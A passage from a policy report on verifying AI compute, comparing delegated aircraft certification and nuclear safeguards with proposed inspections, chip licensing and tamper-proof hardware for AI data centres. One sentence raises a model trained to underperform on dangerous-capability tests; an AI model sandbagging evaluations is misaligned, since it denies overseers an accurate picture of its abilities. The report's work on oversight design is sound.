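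From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks (FAA (2025)). After eight months of similar findings from both, the FAA gave the job back to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA (2026)). The comparison was a sensible way to test a delegated inspector, but it was not a surprise check, because Boeing knew which weeks were its own.

The FAA has been more careful with new designs. It certified the smallest MAX, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other safety-critical areas. An AI regulator could not spend nearly that long on each model, because developers would have replaced the model several times before the review ended.

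### Compute providers with a stake in the developer

Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. Their examples, from early 2024, were OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Google has also invested in Anthropic.

| Developer | Where it gets its compute in 2026 | Ties to its providers |
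|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all of it, including from Microsoft | Microsoft has invested in it |
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all of it, including from Amazon, Google and SpaceX | Amazon and Google have invested in it; Google and SpaceX also compete with it |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly Google's own data centres; Google also rents from SpaceX | Same company as its main provider |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres | Same company |
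| xAI | SpaceX's data centres | Part of SpaceX |

The size of each investment changes as developers raise money, so a regulator would need up-to-date figures from the companies.

Google, Meta and SpaceX are in much the same position as Boeing, since their employees would be checking their employer's work. They might have even less reason to be honest, because an unreported training run might never be discovered, whereas Boeing could not hide a crash.

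Microsoft and Amazon are one step further removed because they would be checking another company. But if a provider owned 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, a report that delayed the developer's next model and cut the developer's value by a fifth would cost the provider $10 billion. That is far more than the highest fine for most developers under the EU's AI Act.

A provider that owns no shares in the developer still has an interest in keeping it as a customer. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a developer that rents 100,000 chips pays about $1.75 billion a year. A specialist firm such as CoreWeave might be more reluctant than Microsoft to offend a customer of that size, because it has fewer other sources of revenue.

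Google invests in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well, but it also competes with Anthropic and might gain from reporting it too readily. A regulator therefore could not assume that any mistakes Google made would always favour its customer.

### What could keep the checks honest

The most drastic remedy is to separate the ownership of compute providers and AI developers. Heim and colleagues want rules that make providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships most likely to lead to collusion. This could mean making Amazon sell its shares in Anthropic, or making Google separate its AI laboratory from its data centres. Developers rely on these companies for funding as well as computing power, so separation could slow them down considerably. Providers would also still have a financial interest in the fees developers pay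 to rent their computers.

A milder rule would let a provider own shares in a developer but require someone else to check the developer too. If a developer supplies its own compute, an outside auditor would have to do the provider's job, including counting compute and confirming what the machines were running. The auditor should not depend on the company for future work, because it would then have the same reason as a provider to please its customer. The regulator could choose the auditor, change it every few years and charge the company for the audits.

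Spot checks are cheaper, but they need to be frequent. Suppose a provider reports every month and the regulator rechecks 10% of reports at random. A provider hiding a three-month training run would have to falsify three reports, and the chance of the regulator rechecking at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

If the regulator rechecked half the reports, the chance would be 87.5%. It could use the higher rate for companies that supply themselves or own shares in their customers, and the lower one for everyone else. These figures assume that a recheck always exposes a false report, so inspectors would need access to the machines and original records as well as the provider's summary. Heim and colleagues also suggest a registry of chip sales and transfers, which would help inspectors find machines a provider had left out.

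Whistleblowers may know about things that an inspector has no reason to look for, as the representatives at Boeing did. Heim and colleagues propose a scheme for reporting violations, which could draw on the 2020 aviation law. A provider's compliance staff should have a duty to report suspected violations directly to the regulator. The law should also protect them from dismissal, override any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports and penalise managers who put pressure on them. This would work best in large companies, where many people know about a training run, because in a small one the manager could probably guess who had reported a violation.

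Heim and colleagues would also make a provider's operating licence or its access to advanced chips depend on honest reporting. Losing either would be a much bigger penalty than the $12 million Boeing paid. But closing a data centre would harm its other customers, and US export licences do not cover chips installed in the United States. Google designs its own AI chips, so losing access to Nvidia's would hurt it less than it would hurt most other providers.

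The FAA imposed a more practical penalty when it took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates and issued them itself. Boeing could still deliver aircraft, but it had to wait for government inspectors. An AI regulator could similarly let a dishonest provider stay open while the regulator's own staff took over the customer checks at the provider's expense. This threat would be credible only if the regulator employed enough qualified people to take over at short notice.

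### The case for delegating anyway

Delegation has a long and mostly successful history. American aviation authorities have used private individuals to help certify aircraft since the 1920s, and regulators in other countries also rely on manufacturers' employees, who know the products best. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million commercial flights a year and had one passenger death. Supporters of delegation can fairly argue that the two 737 MAX crashes should not discredit a system with that record.

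The figure of one death in ten years is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts only US airlines and both MAX aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign ones. The FAA's acting head repeated it to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the Ethiopian crash. The House investigators think the good record itself made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

Even so, an AI regulator would have little choice but to delegate. Developers and providers employ most of the people who understand frontier AI, and pay them far more than a government usually can. In 2021 the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and a budget of $260 million, and it still needed manufacturers' employees to carry out checks. A new AI agency would probably start with far fewer people.

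Which checks a regulator delegates matters more than how many. The FAA's original principle was to leave well-understood work to the company and keep anything new or critical for itself. That principle was sound, but the agency did not follow it with MCAS. For compute, the regulator can delegate identity checks and chip counts, which are well understood and which an inspector can repeat. Judging whether a new model is safe enough to train or release is neither routine nor easy to repeat, so the regulator should keep that decision, even if it has to hire outside experts. It should also take back any delegated check when the facts behind it change, for example when a customer that had registered to run finished models starts training a new one.

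## Nuclear safeguards and the conditions attached to nuclear exports

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Governments that sell nuclear goods usually require buyers to accept safeguards, which makes nuclear trade the closest precedent for joining operating licences to export controls. The FAA relied on Boeing's own staff partly because it had too few engineers to examine every design. Nuclear inspectors are also short of people, but they can count and weigh what they are checking.

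### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to build nuclear weapons and has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The system works roughly like this:

1. The government declares how much uranium, plutonium or thorium each facility holds. It also describes the building and how material moves through it, starting as soon as it decides to build.
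2. The operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, and regularly measures what is there.
3. Inspectors compare these records with the government's reports. They count items, weigh some of them and take samples for a laboratory.
4. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved the material between visits.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds only 517 kg, the other 3 kg are "material unaccounted for". They may have been stolen, but they may also be stuck in the pipes as powder, or a scale may be slightly inaccurate.

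In a very large plant that extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, a 1% measurement error could hide the loss of 80 kg, enough for about ten weapons. Chips are much easier to count, because each is a separate object with a serial number.

Seals make it hard for a government to take nuclear material unnoticed, though they don't physically prevent it. Ansari argues that chips built to enforce AI rules should meet the same "tamper-evident" standard, since a determined government could eventually break into any hardware.

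The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a government can cheat, and several would work in a data centre. The government can falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another facility until the inspectors leave. A data centre operator could borrow chips from another site on inspection day. Inspectors could catch this by checking serial numbers at both sites on the same day.

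### Significant quantities and detection times

Inspectors can't investigate every missing gram, so they plan around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. They also estimate the "conversion time", which is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the factories are ready and the rest of the bomb is finished.

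| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

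Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is considered highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. At 90% enrichment, a significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium.

The detection goals determine how often inspectors visit, and they are looser than they look. A government that already had plutonium metal and a finished bomb design could make the parts in ten days, well before the one-month deadline for detection. Some critics also think the 8 kg threshold is too high because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less plutonium. The numbers still give the agency a definite basis for planning inspections, and they have barely changed in decades.

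### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material and found no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at the same complex the inspectors were visiting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its safeguarded research reactors. The Gulf War stopped this work, and inspectors with much wider powers later uncovered the rest of the weapons programme.

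The accounts for Iraq's declared nuclear material had been broadly right. But the IAEA had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and had little power to find out whether it was complete. A licensing scheme that inspected only licensed data centres would have the same weakness.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Arms Control Association (2026) lists the main changes. Inspectors can visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as factories that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They can ask to enter undeclared sites to resolve inconsistencies, and they can collect environmental samples over a wide area. Governments must also report relevant research and imports.

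Additional Protocols are voluntary, but 144 countries have ratified one. The IAEA can also reward compliance by reducing some routine inspections if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity and therefore concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

### North Korea, South Africa and the limits of detection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, laboratory analysis of samples showed that it had done so more than once. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

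The IAEA's inspectors succeeded in raising the alarm about North Korea in 1993, 13 years before it tested a bomb, but governments could not agree on a lasting response. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years before collapsing in late 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT for the second time in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

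The outcome was better in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs before dismantling them and joining the NPT in 1991. It admitted having built the bombs in 1993, and inspectors used its production records to check that it had declared all its nuclear material. They needed a great deal of cooperation because they had to reconstruct years of production that no outsiders had monitored. A new system for counting AI chips would have a similar problem with the millions already sold.

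The wider record on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is fairly good. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. Safeguards probably helped, but so did American security guarantees, which gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

### Iran since 2002

Iran has put the safeguards system under severe pressure. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and when Iran kept enriching, the Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and applied the Additional Protocol. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although Iran had been complying, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021.

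By June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. If all of it was at 60%, it contained:

440 × 0.6 = 264 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities.

On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from 13 November, almost a year and a half later, in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

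Iran has let inspectors into undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. In a February 2026 letter, Iran said the attacks and threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The bombed sites were attacked again in a war that began on 28 February, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

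Pressure on Iran has not worked so far. Iran responded to an IAEA board resolution in November 2025 by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 and voted 23 to 3 in September to report it to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any response. In November, Iranian MPs debated leaving the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

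Inspectors can therefore report publicly, and quite precisely, what they no longer know, but they cannot force a country to let them in. The bombing may also make other governments more cautious about what they declare. A country that gave inspectors the layout and power connections of its largest data centres might worry that an enemy would obtain this information.

### The conditions nuclear suppliers impose

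Suppliers can also apply pressure by refusing to sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

At first, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group required safeguards mainly on the goods they sold. A buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor while building bombs with material from a reactor it had made itself. Since 1992, the group's rules have required buyers outside the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activity before members sell them reactors or fuel. In 2011, the group tightened its conditions for selling technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Buyers of either technology now also need an Additional Protocol or,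 until they have one, suitable arrangements with the IAEA, such as a regional accounting system.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own export licences. The group has no inspectors, so it relies on the IAEA to check whether buyers keep their promises.

The United States adds conditions of its own. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before American companies can make major nuclear exports to a country. Each agreement has to meet nine criteria, which are easier to follow in terms of what they allow the United States to do:

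- **Keep checking.** Safeguards on the transferred material and equipment never expire, and a buyer that is not a nuclear-weapon state must accept them on all its nuclear activity.
- **Control what happens next.** The buyer needs American consent to pass the material on, enrich it or reprocess it.
- **Insist on security.** The buyer must protect the material physically, including any that it produces with American equipment.
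- **Ask for everything back.** The United States can demand the return of its exports if the buyer tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.

An export licence for AI chips could carry similar terms. The US approvals for data centres abroad included some of these terms, but only for the approved operator's sites. The nuclear rule covers a whole country, so the equivalent for chips would be refusing to sell them to a country until all its large data centres were open to inspection.

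The right to demand exports back is probably the least useful of these powers, because a government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to return its reactor.

### The exception for India

The United States also pressed hardest for an exception to the rule for India. India never joined the NPT, tested more weapons in 1998 and would not accept safeguards on its military facilities. That ruled out almost all nuclear trade with it. But President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors.

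Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to allow a nuclear agreement with India. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards and continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its rule requiring full safeguards. Several smaller members objected but gave way after heavy American lobbying.

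Supporters could point out that inspectors gained access to more of India's reactors and that India later signed an Additional Protocol, although critics call it a weak one. India had little reason to accept any of this without nuclear trade in return.

Exempting India weakened the rule. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear technology saw India get the technology and keep its weapons. Imported fuel for India's civilian reactors also left more of its own scarce uranium available for bombs. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which has no such exemption, on the doubtful grounds that an older agreement covered them. Expected sales had helped to justify India's exemption, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since.

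The 2026 agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia suggests that India was not the only exception. For years, American negotiators asked Saudi Arabia to accept an Additional Protocol, and it refused. The Trump administration dropped the demand and accepted extra inspections only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The agreement could also let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, possibly with American technology, after a two-year joint study. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to come into force in December, although the next Congress could make it hard to carry out.

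A common defence of the Saudi deal is that Russia or China would otherwise sell the kingdom nuclear technology under fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because neither country has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology so far.

### Why no number of chips is a significant quantity

It is tempting to look for a number of AI chips that would correspond to 8 kg of plutonium. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, and suppose again that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then needs:

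10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A developer can supply those chip-seconds with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer.

| Length of the run | Chips needed | Power, at about 1.1 kW a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 108 megawatts |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 36 megawatts |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 9 megawatts |
| 3 years | 2,600 | 3 megawatts |

Running 1,000 chips for eight years completes the same training run as running 96,000 chips for a month, whereas someone with 1 kg of plutonium still has only 1 kg after eight years. Any fixed threshold on the number of chips is therefore either too high to catch a patient developer or too low to be practical. A count that missed 0.5% of OpenAI's approximately 1.7 million chips would miss 8,500, enough to complete that training run in a year.

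A regulator could set the limit in chip-hours instead, but an inspector can't measure those by visiting a building and counting chips. Someone has to continuously record what the chips are doing, or seal the ones that are supposed to be switched off.

The calculation gives a rough guide to how often inspectors should look for hidden chips. If they searched a country every 90 days and always found any secret data centre, a developer would need at least 32,000 hidden chips to finish a training run before the next search. If a data centre could stay hidden for three years, 2,600 would be enough. With better searches, inspectors could therefore miss more hidden chips without letting a developer finish a run.

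The number of chips that inspectors need to detect also falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the month-long run will take only about 10,700 chips in two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the limit whenever a new model matches the previous best with less compute, but inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller hidden data centres.

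### Other ways in which chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so any that a government hides today will still be dangerous many generations from now. Chips break or become obsolete, so an inspector's failure to notice missing chips matters less over time, unless the developer has already used them to train a dangerous model. Nuclear safeguards follow material through a reactor and cover the plutonium it produces. The equivalent for AI would be to track a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can copy them without anything going missing from the original stock.

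Nuclear material and AI chips both have peaceful and dangerous uses, but the uses of nuclear material are easier to tell apart. Most reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and inspectors can measure the level. Enrichment is an imperfect guide, because reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors have no equivalent measurement for chips and have to know what they are running, since the same chips can recommend videos and train a model for cyberattacks on the same day.

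Chips can be easier or harder to hide than centrifuges, depending on how many there are. A data centre drawing 108 megawatts needs a large power connection and gives off a lot of heat. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can help find undeclared sites. Centrifuges can fit into a small or underground building. But a 9-megawatt data centre looks much like any other, and a developer could hide its training run among legitimate work without hiding the building. Enrichment can also leave traces of uranium that inspectors pick up with a cotton swab years later, while computing leaves nothing comparable once the operator has deleted the records.

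Nuclear safeguards are meant to catch cheating by governments, which control the police, the borders and often the nuclear plant. Because compute is privately owned, an operating licence is mainly meant to catch cheating by companies, and a government that wants to enforce its own law can search their offices and question their staff. A national licensing scheme could therefore rely on much weaker technical checks than the IAEA needs. Those checks would not be enough if a government helped its companies cheat or trained a dangerous model itself.

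Inspections can expose commercial secrets in both the nuclear and AI industries. Enrichment companies protect their centrifuge designs, and the Additional Protocol lets a government keep sensitive equipment out of an inspector's sight as long as the inspector can still do the job. This works because nuclear inspectors mainly need to know how much material there is. An AI inspector who needed to confirm what a developer had trained might have to see the code, and a useful training method may be short enough for the inspector to memorize.

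### The argument over the comparison

Many people have called for an IAEA for AI, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. The debate grew rapidly in 2023, and several nuclear specialists advised against copying the IAEA system too closely.

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the comparison and set out the main objections to it. One is that efforts to control nuclear technology began with failures, and governments often strengthened the rules only after a crisis, a pattern that could be disastrous with AI. Some critics also think that America's efforts to contain the technology did more than international cooperation to reduce the danger. Other objections are that AI systems spread more easily than nuclear technology, and that the ways they might cause a catastrophe are less clear than the path from enriched uranium to a bomb.

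Backovsky and Bryson accept most of these facts but think they matter less than critics suppose. Computing depends on buildings, electricity and chips, all of which need physical protection much as nuclear plants do. They mainly want to copy the IAEA's combination of technical skill, political independence and legitimacy. Their best example is from 2003, when its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, disputed US evidence at the Security Council that Iraq had revived its weapons programme.

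That is a good reason to want independent inspectors, but it doesn't show that they would have anything as definite as plutonium to inspect. It is also in some tension with Backovsky and Bryson's other main point, that the system worked because the United States led it. US leadership is largely why the India exception happened, too.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more selective and wants an institution "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA. Gomes is concerned with models whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face already hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and in one experiment researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Restricting these models would push people towards suppliers that nobody supervises, so Gomes would put the safeguards into the chips that run them. New chips could perhaps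 include such safeguards, but millions of older chips without them would remain in use.

The critics' claim about containment is hard to settle, because suppliers and inspectors worked together. The United States could refuse to sell a reactor, but once it sold one, it needed the IAEA to report what the buyer did with it. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls US chip controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but so far those controls have no independent inspectors.

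The hardest part of the nuclear system to copy may be its membership. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily accept some inspections of their civilian facilities and can withdraw material from inspection. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance is in the United States and about 15% is in China. A treaty that gave those two countries the same privilege would leave about 90% of the world's AI cluster performance subject only to voluntary inspection.

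## Proposals for international inspection of AI data centres

Researchers have proposed three plans that would give outsiders access to AI data centres. These plans are closer to nuclear inspections, in which inspectors enter the facilities they check, than to the earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues for an aviation-style organisation that would examine only national regulators. No government has adopted any of the three plans.

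### Three plans and what they ask of a compute provider

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would build on one another:

1. National regulators would require notice of training runs above a compute threshold. In time they would assess the risks of each run in advance and could refuse permission, as they can with a rocket launch.
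2. An International AI Agency would align these national rules and check that companies and data centres followed them.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies would eventually carry out frontier training together at heavily guarded sites.

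A large run could take place only in a secure data centre that auditors had checked. The compute provider would also send the auditors regular, anonymised reports on how its chips were used. To check the reports, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from the researcher Yonadav Shavit. A chip that doesn't solve the puzzle in time may be running an undeclared job, though the auditor learns nothing about the job.

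This test makes most sense for chips that should be idle, since a declared job could also delay the answer. Suppose an operator says that 20,000 chips are idle but has secretly put 2,600 of them to work, enough to reach 10^26 operations in three years. If the auditor tests 20 of the 20,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one busy chip is:

1 − 0.87^20 ≈ 94%.

A regulator would halt a run that broke the rules and could penalise both the developer and the data centre. The more serious penalty would be for countries with inadequate regulation, which would lose access to new chips. Belfield argues that countries could not avoid this by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon goes out of date. The plan's starting point was the US reporting duties that Trump revoked in January 2025.

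Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommended in 2025, national AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine each model above it during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report how much compute each used. Inspectors could make routine visits or go to a site that another country suspected, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and both the United States and China would need to join.

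The institutes would find it hard to decide when to order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well but be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti would prefer more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial with amateurs. This could take months, and somebody would have to decide whether training could continue in the meantime.

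Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid this problem with a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop any training run that crossed a compute limit, whatever the tests showed. Cloud providers would have to identify large customers, log their compute use and refuse to supply more than the limit to anyone without approval. Providers that broke the rules could face fines, bans or prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. They also propose licensing chip factories and limiting their output, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets quotas for controlled medicines.

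| | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the provider do? | Run a secure data centre, admit auditors and report chip use | Identify customers and report their compute | Identify customers, keep logs and refuse unapproved large jobs |
| Who inspects? | National regulators and auditors, later the international agency | Safety institutes and private auditors check developers; an international body might inspect sites | National regulators, certified auditors and an international body |
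| What triggers action? | A run without notice or approval, or one that breaks the standards | A finding of unacceptable risk | A run that would cross the compute limit |
| What is the sanction? | A halt and penalties; no new chips for the country | A pause, which governments enforce | Automatic shutdown of the chips; penalties for the provider |

Belfield's plan comes closest to an operating licence, because a company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of chips. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is weakest when a government doesn't want to pause its own leading developer. They suggest trade and shared technology as reasons to comply, but set no penalty for a government that refuses.

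### Hardware that the provider can't overrule

A provider, or a government helping it, could falsify the records that all three plans rely on. Another approach is to build the checks into the hardware so that nobody has to trust the provider. The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe. It would work like this:

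1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it.
3. During training, the guarantee processor counts operations. It attaches a receipt to each intermediate result it sends to another device, so that thousands of devices can produce one total without counting anything twice.
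4. The devices sign a statement about the finished model, for example that training took fewer than 10^26 operations. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the code or even the exact total.
5. The chip's owner, or a group of governments, can also install rules. The guarantee processor might then refuse to continue a large run without a valid licence.
6. The device needs a software update every three months or so. If it doesn't get one, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip.
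7. If somebody tries to open the case, the device wipes its secret keys and can no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

An owner could use the counting and signing voluntarily, just to prove a claim. If the rules and updates were compulsory, each chip would in effect have its own operating licence and would stop working when that licence expired.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, and it is very hard to prove that this hasn't happened without revealing how the model was trained. Petrie and colleagues also expected US export controls to help create demand for the technology, but their main example was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

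A cruder option, offline licensing, gives each chip a budget of operations and requires its owner to apply for more when the budget runs out. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add this to existing chips with a software update, possibly within a year, though owners might forge licences. An H100 would need a budget of about 10^21 operations for a month's work, so a developer with 96,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations in a month without any chip exceeding its budget. The licensor would therefore have to add up the budgets each developer held.

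Some researchers think inspections could work with the chips that data centres already have. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the California research institute MIRI, describes a system in which the operator commits to a record of its computations. Trusted computers then repeat a random sample of them to check whether the results match. Inspectors could use this to tell training from inference, or to check that a data centre was running only approved models.

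A related essay, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that aggregate figures, such as the number of operations used in training or the share of compute used for inference, would not be enough to expose secret development. If so, the figures a compute provider can easily supply would not satisfy a rival government, even if the provider were honest.

### What inspectors could use now

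Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness in April 2026. These are some of the main ones:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, power meters, customs data, on-site inspections, cutting off customers, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identification, a chip registry, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and has no prototype good enough for regulation | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEGs, off-switches inside chips |
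| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed a cryptographic approval |

Location checks need relatively little new work. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Moving a chip 8,000 km further from the server would add about 80 milliseconds to the round trip through optical fibre. Belfield's figure of a few microseconds for a chip smuggled from Europe to China is far too low. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

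The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most are generally among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that governance features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, such chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Governments would also need the few companies that make advanced chips to cooperate, and working through those companies will give governments less influence if China learns to make comparable chips.

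A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, power meters and providers' records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that these could be enough. Inspectors would work alongside laboratory and data centre staff, question them and examine the equipment, making an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. The argument is persuasive for sites that inspectors know about, but a government would first have to admit the inspectors.

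### The talks and pacing proposals of late 2026

Calls for a slowdown became much more prominent in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

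The United States and China have started talks on AI, but they have not announced any inspections. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control".

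On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

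Only some of these commitments would need checks inside data centres:

| Commitment | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Nothing from inside a data centre, although inspectors might find incidents that a government had not reported |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Nothing, because the public can see what Anthropic releases |
| Anthropic's training delay | Providers' records, which could show whether a very large job was running |
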